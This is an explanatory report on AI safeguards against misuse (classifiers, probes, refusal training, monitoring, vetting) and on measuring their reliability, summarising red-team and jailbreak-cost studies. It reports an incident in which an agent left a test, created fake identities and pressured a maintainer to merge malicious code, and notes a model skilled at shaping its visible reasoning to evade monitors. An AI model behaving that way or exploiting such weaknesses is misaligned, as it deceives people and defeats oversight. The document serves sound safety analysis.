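# Whether Reliable Techniques for Controlling Advanced AI Models Exist, and How Their Use Could Be Verified

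## What is a behaviour control technique, and what would make one reliable?

A behaviour control technique is any method that an AI model's developer uses to constrain what the model says or does. Some techniques are applied during training, such as teaching a model to refuse requests for help building a bomb. Others are part of the software around the finished model, such as a classifier, which is a smaller model that labels requests, answers or internal activity as allowed or forbidden. A safeguard is a technique that a company has installed in a product or in its own internal systems. Most of the interest is in frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models can write software and answer graduate-level science questions, and these abilities could also help somebody build a weapon.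 Anyone relying on the safeguards, especially a regulator, needs to know how well they work and whether they are running.

### Why a model's behaviour is learned

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. Because the choice is random, the same question can get a refusal one time and an answer the next.

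The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers set them in two stages. In pre-training, they train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it broad knowledge but does not teach it how to behave. In post-training, they train it to imitate good answers, or they grade answers it produces and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training against harmful answers usually happens in post-training.

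No one ever writes the behaviour down as a rule. A programmer at a bank can point to the line of code that stops a customer from withdrawing more than the balance. A language model has no such line forbidding it to explain nerve agents. It has only a tendency to refuse, somewhere in its weights, that scored well in training. Anthropic conceded in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

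OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example of this, in which the company's models began to mention goblins habitually. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff eventually traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, where the reward for a playful style had also favoured answers with creatures in them. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. But the habit had also grown, at nearly the same relative rate, in training samples without that setting. OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the reward. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it came out with the same habit, so the company added a written instruction against mentioning goblins in its coding tool. Developers also use rewards to teach refusals, and they cannot tell from the reward alone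 how far the learned behaviour will spread, so they have to test the model to find out.

The public uses systems built around models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The company can also add standing instructions to every query. People often reach the same model through several routes, called deployment surfaces, such as an app, an interface for outside programmers, a cloud reseller or the company's own internal tools. Each route can have different safeguards. If a model is open-weight, meaning the developer publishes its parameters, anyone can run and alter a copy, which does not come with the developer's own filters and monitors.

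### Misuse and unsanctioned conduct

Safeguards have two things to control. One is misuse, in which a person does harm with a model's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. If the model would normally refuse, the hacker needs a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

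Unsanctioned conduct is harmful or forbidden action that a model takes without anyone asking for it. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, describes an example from July 2026. AISI had given several AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task on their own over many steps) a hacking exercise on a simulated network. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, left the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, it invented several online identities and used them to press the project's human maintainer to approve the code, which the maintainer refused to do.

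AISI gives serious caveats. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. It also could not tell whether the agent treated the maintainer as a real person or as part of a fictional test.

That last doubt is a good reason to prefer "unsanctioned conduct" to the more common term "misalignment". Shah and colleagues call something misalignment only if the AI system *knowingly* causes harm that its developer did not intend. If an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it has no record that maintenance is overdue, it has, in their terms, made a mistake. The distinction helps engineers choose a remedy, but it is nearly unusable for outsiders who want to count incidents, since even people with the full logs may be unable to tell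 what the agent knew.

Misuse and unsanctioned conduct call for different defences. Against the hacker, it makes sense to check the request. In AISI's case the request was legitimate and would have passed any check, so only something that watched the agent's actions could have intervened, and AISI had no monitoring built to do so during the exercise. Reducing unsanctioned conduct can also increase the risk of misuse, because training that makes a model follow its users' wishes more faithfully makes it more useful to a user with bad ones. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) notes that the worry about standard training methods raising the risk of misuse is not new, and sees no compelling reason at present to expect that developers will be able to prevent misuse effectively.

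### Works, installed, installed everywhere

The conclusion that AI developers can control how their models respond to harmful requests depends on three separate claims: that a technique works, that the developer announcing it has installed it, and that all other developers have too. A company's announcement that its new classifier stopped nearly every harmful request in testing does not establish all three.

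The test shows only whether the technique works, and only for the version and attacks tested. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends regular reassessment because a safeguard that was strong enough at launch may not remain so as new jailbreaks appear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), which describes the practice of the industry body's own members, treats implementing a protection and assessing whether it reduces risk as separate tasks. It says that whether training-based methods can reliably meet the known difficulties "remains an open question".

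A developer may have a technique installed on some machines but not others, and this can change from day to day. AISI's exercise, for example, included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled, as is common in such testing, while the public version had them on. Laboratory results on the classifiers' quality could not have shown which version had them enabled.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework, a document describing how a company plans to manage risk, in 2025. Such risk management was still largely voluntary. The report also found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers safeguard most of the leading models, and least about those that companies use only internally. Even near-universal adoption of safeguards may not do much to prevent misuse, because a person who wants help with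 a weapon needs only one sufficiently capable product to fail.

### Two senses of "reliable"

Even in the narrowest claim, that a technique works, "reliable" can mean two things. It can mean a low failure rate in ordinary use, measured as the share of requests people actually send that get a response the safeguard should have stopped. It can also mean resistance to search, measured by the time, money and skill someone needs to find an input that defeats the safeguard. A good score on one implies rather little about the other. A system that fails on one everyday request in a million has an excellent failure rate, but it has hardly any resistance to search if an amateur can find the phrasing that triggers the failure in an afternoon.

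Judging whether a technique is reliable requires defining what counts as a failure and who is trying to cause one. AISI suggests that developers start by rewriting their usage policies, changing "users are not allowed to" do something into "safeguards must prevent users from" doing it, which gives a requirement that a system can fail. The requirement should also name the kind of attacker the developer expects. A safeguard can also err by refusing legitimate requests, such as a medical question, and nobody would pay for a model that avoided leaking secrets by refusing everything.

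The link between a failure rate and the chance of trouble is a short formula. If each try has a probability p of producing a failure, and the tries are independent of one another, then the chance that a single try passes safely is 1 − p, the chance that n tries all pass safely is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, an attacker who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. With three hundred tries, the chance rises to 95%. If the safeguard fails only 0.1% of the time, the attacker needs about a thousand tries for a 63% chance, which is not much of an obstacle for someone who can automate them with a script.

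The formula also shows that a test with no failures doesn't rule out a low failure rate. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still get through 1,000 test requests without a failure about one time in twenty. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

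Real requests differ in how likely they are to draw out the bad behaviour, so Jones and colleagues give each query i its own probability p_i instead of using a single p. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). They found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and that these probabilities grow predictably enough with the number of queries to be forecast. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful to a developer before a launch, but the misuse forecasts assume that attackers do not adapt.

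Attackers adapt, so their attempts are not independent draws. Suppose a control technique fails once in a million times on 999 queries and half the time on one other. Its average failure rate is about 0.05%, and a test that runs each query once has an even chance of detecting no failures. But an attacker who finds the weak query can repeat it, and ten repetitions give him a better than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. He can also share it with others. NIST, the US standards institute, reported an early measurement of this effect in tests of whether outsiders could hijack an AI agent. An upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but the attacks' success rate rose dramatically once testers developed new ones for that particular model.

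Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. If a filter blocks a certain phrasing every time, repeating it doesn't help the attacker, and a company that bans accounts after repeated alarms keeps n small. An adversary's true chance of success can therefore be higher or lower than the formula gives. Google DeepMind responds, according to Shah and colleagues, by giving its own testers unfair advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers can.

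Attempts at unsanctioned actions can be linked even when there is no outside attacker. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but these runs were not all independent, because one agent had left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used. Attempts within a run can also be linked, because an agent that meets an obstacle keeps looking for a way around it and is effectively searching for a failure.

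How low a failure rate has to be depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose a system receives one billion requests a day. (ChatGPT's consumer plans alone handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, by Chatterji and colleagues' count.) If 100 million of the system's requests ask for help with spelling and it gets one in a thousand wrong, it gives 100,000 bad corrections a day, most of which users will fix themselves. If one request in a million, or 1,000 a day, seeks serious help with a weapon and the safeguard fails at the same rate, the expected result is one dangerous answer a day. Even on the generous assumption that the attempts are independent, fewer than one week in a thousand would pass without one. To reduce the expected number to one in ten years, the safeguard could fail only once in 3.65 million such requests, and a test of a few thousand queries could not confirm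 a rate that low.

The share of dangerous requests in that sum is an assumption. A person who gets a dangerous answer also still needs materials and skill to make a weapon, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is difficult to say how far material barriers still hold such people back. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) says that developers have run large exercises in which testers attack the safeguards, but that the field has no systematic way to turn the results into a risk estimate that could guide decisions.

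## How do today's techniques constrain what a model does?

Suppose a man with some laboratory training asks Claude Fable, the most capable model that Anthropic offers to the general public, for step-by-step help growing a dangerous virus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, which reports the company's tests before release, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Several safeguards are meant to keep the man from getting that help. Anthropic built some of them into the model months before he asked, and others run while the model answers or afterward.

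### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Developers can intervene earliest by deleting dangerous text from the training data before pre-training, so that the model never learns from it. They find this text with keyword lists or with classifiers that score each document. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on data without texts on dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons. The models scored low on questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

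Deciding what to delete is hard. The Frontier Model Forum points out that pathogen data that could help an attacker also lets a model help with vaccines, and that some of the knowledge a model needs to defend computer systems could also help someone attack them. A dangerous ability may also survive the deletion, because a model can combine facts that are harmless individually or use information in the prompt.

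Deletion adds no computation or delay when someone uses the model, and it applies to every copy of the weights, which makes it attractive for open-weight models. But legitimate users, such as virologists, lose the same knowledge as the man in the example, and the developer cannot simply restore it for them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, training the deleted material back into a copy of the model later, and finds this reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an adversary. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which steers the dangerous knowledge into a small subset of the parameters during training. The developer can then remove those parameters from the public version and keep them in a version for trusted users.

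Anthropic's account of Fable 5.1's training data mentions filtering by classification but does not name the subjects filtered. The company still rates the model as useful to a weapon-maker, so preventing that use depends mostly on the other layers of protection.

### Training the model to refuse

The next layer is post-training. After the model has learned to imitate good refusals, developers usually turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score r. It fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

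σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the two answers score the same, the probability is 50%. If a polite refusal scores two points higher than a recipe for growing the virus, the formula predicts that people will prefer the refusal 88% of the time. The developer then uses these scores to train the main model.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers also use AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparisons. Anthropic introduced a version called constitutional AI in 2022. A model drafted an answer, criticised the draft against a written principle and rewrote it, and Anthropic trained on the rewritten answers. A model then chose between pairs of answers according to the principles, and those choices replaced the human ones. Today Claude's constitution states how the model should act and why, and the system card says that post-training aims at behaviour that aligns with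 the constitution's values. It is less clear how far such training carries over to situations unlike the training examples.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies on models writing out their reasoning before they answer, as many now do. The researchers gave a model a request together with OpenAI's written safety policy, and collected reasoning that applied the policy to the request. A second model, also given the policy, graded the results, and the researchers kept the good ones. They then trained the model on these examples without the policy in the prompt, so it had to learn the rules and how to apply them. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded answers that complied with the policy. Given the request about the virus, a model trained this way might write that the request falls under a forbidden category, consider whether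 it can safely answer in part, and then refuse. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines unsafe behaviour in reasoning models trained this way and attributes it to the underlying base model.

Refusal training uses the developer's computing time once. Deliberation also makes the user wait and pay for the model's reasoning tokens on every request. Models with these safeguards can still refuse little legitimate work. In Anthropic's tests, its latest model at the time, Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards), rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. But it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Its results improved when Anthropic tested it on claude.ai, where the company adds standing safety instructions to the conversation.

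### Classifiers around the model

Training a model to refuse only makes refusal likely, so developers add classifiers that can block a request or cut off an answer whatever the main model does. Anthropic has published the most detail about how it builds its classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a list of rules in plain English. They call this list a constitution too, but it only defines which topics are forbidden, such as buying restricted chemicals, and which are allowed, such as high-school chemistry. They found that listing the allowed topics was essential for avoiding needless refusals.

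A model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers for each category. To get more examples, the researchers translated and paraphrased these, put them into the form of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They added harmless requests and answers and trained two classifiers on the result. The input classifier scores the user's request. The output classifier estimates, at each token the main model produces, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. Ordinary users can therefore read the answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end.

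Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,681 chemical-weapons jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training examples. The guarded model blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model relying on refusal training alone. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled. The increase was more noticeable among questions about chemistry.

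These figures describe a later system than the one people attacked at length. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get an earlier prototype to answer ten questions about weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and no report contained all ten answers at even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so it would have been useless as a product. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, found one universal jailbreak.

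Further testing exposed two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design. One weakness was that the output classifier scored answers without the questions that prompted them. The attacks tended to make the model less competent, which is a drawback for the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This increased computation by half, so they built a cascade to reduce it. A classifier that uses little computation screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because an alarm only triggers a closer check.

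In the final design, the cheap stage is a linear probe. While a language model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations, which the software normally discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a number learned in training, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are learned numbers, and σ is the same function as in the reward model. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not stop an answer. It needs very little computation because the main model has already computed the activations. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

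The table compares four designs. It counts an attack as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
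| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and convincing. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first seems. The final system refuses 0.05% of traffic, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the older design refused only 0.073% when tested in 2026, so the drop from that figure is about a third.

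The evidence on breaches is even weaker, because testers found only one serious breach of the final system in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. The usual 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028 breaches per thousand attempts, above the older design's measured rate. The experiment therefore cannot establish that the final system is harder to break than the others, though it may well be. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Expert testers outside the programme had found some for the two-stage cascade without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.

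In a system that receives a billion requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500,000 refusals a day. If one request in a million seeks serious help with a weapon, as in the earlier example, the system receives 1,000 such requests a day. A classifier that caught all of them would still refuse 499 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

### A weaker model for most people, the full model for some

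The man in the example asked a plain question. Many requests in biology are harder to judge, because legitimate scientists also have to handle dangerous things. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine is meant to protect against, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

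Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably harmless but close to prohibited ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the launch in June 2026, the classifiers blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic says it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers.

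When a classifier fires on Fable, the system can send the request to a weaker model instead of just blocking it. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The weaker model was initially Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, requests about biology and chemistry now go to Opus 5, while those about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. The man with the virus would see a notice that the model had switched, and Opus 5 would handle his question with less knowledge of biology and with its own refusals and classifiers.

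A fallback matters little to a student who asks how viruses copy themselves, since Opus 5 can answer that well, but it matters much more to a research scientist. Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier in August 2026 and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. But virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger them, and the company advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research. The checks also cover files, web search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Outside programmers who use Fable through the developer interface have to set up fallbacks themselves, or a blocked request stops.

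Closing a gap in a model's safeguards can cause more false alarms. In June, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Vetted access is meant for the people whose work the safeguards hinder most. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable under the name Mythos, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, to individuals and organisations it has checked. Biologists apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program and security specialists through its Cyber Verification Program. The current versions keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, and Mowshowitz's commentary on the new system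 card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also identifies the safeguards as the only difference.

A vetted virologist and the man in the example would therefore use the same weights. Any extra help she gets depends on the software around the model and on Anthropic's judgement of who she is. Vetting needs hardly any computing power, but it takes time, shuts out legitimate researchers who have not applied or do not qualify, and lets an approved user who turns out to be dishonest get much more help from the model.

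### Monitoring and account bans

Some harmful activity becomes visible only over many steps. For example, an agent told to fix a server might start copying passwords, even though the request was harmless and no single command may look alarming. Developers therefore also run monitors that examine a longer stretch of activity, including the reasoning the model writes out as it works.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system of this kind that the company uses on its own research. Classifiers score the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to a series of automated investigators that use progressively more computing. The investigators check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert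 within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. The most serious alerts go to staff on call, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This avoids delaying the model's other work, but an agent could do a lot of harm in the hour that may pass before staff pause it.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the models being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. The figure for Anthropic's classifiers is far lower, at 1%, but they screen conversations for dangerous weapons information, while OpenAI's investigators may have to review everything an agent did during a long task. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a spokesperson's explanation that the 20% reflects internal research, so it is not an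 overhead on every ChatGPT conversation.

This kind of monitoring also depends on the written reasoning being informative. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models so far at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which the company treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Developers can keep records of what an account has asked for, so that they can look for misuse over time. Anthropic says it analyses patterns of misuse after the fact. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the research firm Forrester, reports that Anthropic keeps data from these models for 30 days in almost all cases, partly to detect new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests. Keeping this data reduces privacy, a particular concern for businesses that would rather the company kept nothing.

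If the records show that somebody is attacking the safeguards, the developer can close the account. The attacker then needs a new account to keep trying, although each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and the developer closes an account after five failures. An attacker then has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99^5) of succeeding with each account, so he needs about 20 accounts on average. That requirement may stop him if each account requires an identity document, but it is only a nuisance if he can open accounts with throwaway email addresses.

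Fable's open access makes the stronger version difficult. When the US government restricted foreigners' access to the model in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It may have similar trouble recognising a banned user who comes back under another name. Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has produced anything, which makes failed attempts cost money, including for innocent scientists whose requests set off the classifier.

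### Why two filters are weaker than they look

The argument for several layers is that a harmful request has to get past all of them. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 10% of the requests that the first one missed, so 1% of harmful requests get past both. A third independent filter with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.1%.

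This calculation fails if the filters tend to miss the same requests. When each filter misses a share p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

When p is 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% times ρ. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the 1% for independent filters. If the correlation is 1, both filters miss exactly the same requests, and the second adds no protection.

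Developers have good reasons to expect their filters' failures to be positively correlated. They often train the filters on the same examples, following the same rules and starting from similar models. A request in an unusual language, or an ambiguous one such as a question about live vaccines, may be hard for all of them. Attackers also adapt, so they end up looking for inputs on which the filters fail together.

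Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added by running a random tenth of their testers' prompts against several versions of the system. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no refusal training and 14% of the time on one with it. The first figure is low, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, so even a model without safeguards gave them little useful information. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

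The input classifier let through about one in seven of the attacks that had succeeded without it, and the output classifier let through one in four of those that remained. The output classifier may have let through a larger share because the remaining attacks were harder, which would mean the two classifiers' errors were correlated, or because it was weaker. The layers together did much better than refusal training alone.

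Using filters that work on different information can make their errors more independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on the model's activations and a separate classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, and it used less compute. This is the main reason the final system gives the probe 55% of the weight in its decision and the classifier 45%.

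Layers can also fail together because they rely on the same faulty software, even if they detect different things. During Anthropic's 2025 exercise, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a mistake in the software around the output classifier, which kept delivering up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. A second output classifier connected to the same software could have failed in the same way.

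## How well do safeguards hold against people who try to defeat them?

Anthropic tested its classifiers on its own product, using its own questions and definition of a breach. Outside testers have attacked several developers' safeguards, with results that look contradictory. In the summer of 2026, one group found no general way past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while another found one in every round of testing.

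### What experts can do in a few hours

The red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which covers two years of its work. A universal jailbreak gets past safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can keep using it through a long project. The answers the team obtained this way were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

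Defeating safeguards now takes more effort, at least in biology. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress. For the first system, the expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time originally spent discovering it. The second system required a new discovery. Both figures also measure the time taken to make the model comply reliably, and a compliant answer may still be wrong or too technical for a novice.

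Other safeguards improved much less. Basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems. AISI often found it much easier to get models to help with harmful requests outside biology than within it, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models were hardly any better defended. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with the success rate of attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. If so, developers cannot expect safeguards to get stronger just because their models improve.

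AISI's newer results concern hacking. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's red team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The trade publication CybersecAsia reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 within hours, possibly the same attack, and that OpenAI added detection systems to GPT-5.6. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch in July, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card.

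Safeguards may still be improving despite these times. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the red team, stresses that attacks grow more sophisticated as defences improve. A safeguard that takes this year's testers six hours to break may therefore be stronger than one that took last year's testers just as long.

AISI's testers also get help that a criminal would not. For their work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models, CyberScoop reports. Penligent says the attacks on GPT-5.6 that took only hours relied on extensive "grey-box" access, meaning partial knowledge of the system's internals. Such access helps developers find weaknesses before launch, but it makes the time these attacks took a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

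### The price of a ready-made attack

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, tested four companies' flagship models to measure how cheaply someone could break each one with mostly public attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a library of known methods, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The researchers tried these attacks on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking.

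To save money, the researchers first tested each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped any that worked on fewer than four. They repeated this with 24 new requests, then tested the remaining attacks on the domain's full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%).

An automated judge counted an answer as a success if it complied, addressed what the attacker wanted and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. When the researchers compared the judge's ratings with people's on 600 answers, it had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the counts in the table are probably too low.

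| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain, without biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

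FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives lower prices for Grok, $58 overall and $24 for hacking alone. Those figures are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The table instead estimates what an attacker would pay to find and confirm a single jailbreak. The $14,200 figure was calculated the same way, so the table gives the fairer comparison. On these figures, breaking Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol costs at least 69 times as much as breaking Grok in the domains where Grok failed.

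The $14,200 minimum cost depends partly on how many attacks the researchers tried. As in the earlier example of 1,000 clean test requests, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as 0.3%. FAR.AI's library allows more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000 working attacks, though many would be near copies. If the researchers had tried twice as many attacks and still found none that worked, the 0.3% limit would have halved and the minimum cost would have roughly doubled, even with the same models.

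Timm and colleagues used only attacks fixed in advance. They left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's responses and cost more, but can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems. They also did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help someone build a weapon. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

The wide gap between the models did not appear in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four, including Grok and Gemini. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the previous version of Grok, 4.3, but none for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI tested Fable in July, before Anthropic loosened the classifiers that blocked almost all biology requests, so Fable's result in biology is little evidence of how well it could tell a dangerous question from an innocent one.

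### Is weak security a choice?

FAR.AI used the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date defences that stop known or easily discovered attacks of these kinds from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. Meeting the standard does not certify that a model is secure. A model that fails can be broken with attacks that other companies already block with methods they have described publicly, such as filters and probes. The announcement concludes that security now depends on developers' choices rather than on the limits of technology.

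The leaderboard supports this claim for the attacks it covers. Two companies stopped all of them, and Grok's developer closed the gap in biology from one version to the next, while Grok's safeguards in the other four domains stayed as weak or got weaker. AISI's conclusion about effort also supports the claim. Anthropic estimates that its newest classifiers add roughly 1% to computing costs, so cost is a poor excuse for weak safeguards.

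But the choice requires more than computing power. Timm and colleagues say that the strongest safeguards seem to have taken more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so a company could not match them quickly. The leaderboard also does not count refusals of harmless requests, so a company could raise its rank by refusing most chemistry questions. And the claim does not extend to attackers like AISI's, because no developer has yet shown that it can keep them out.

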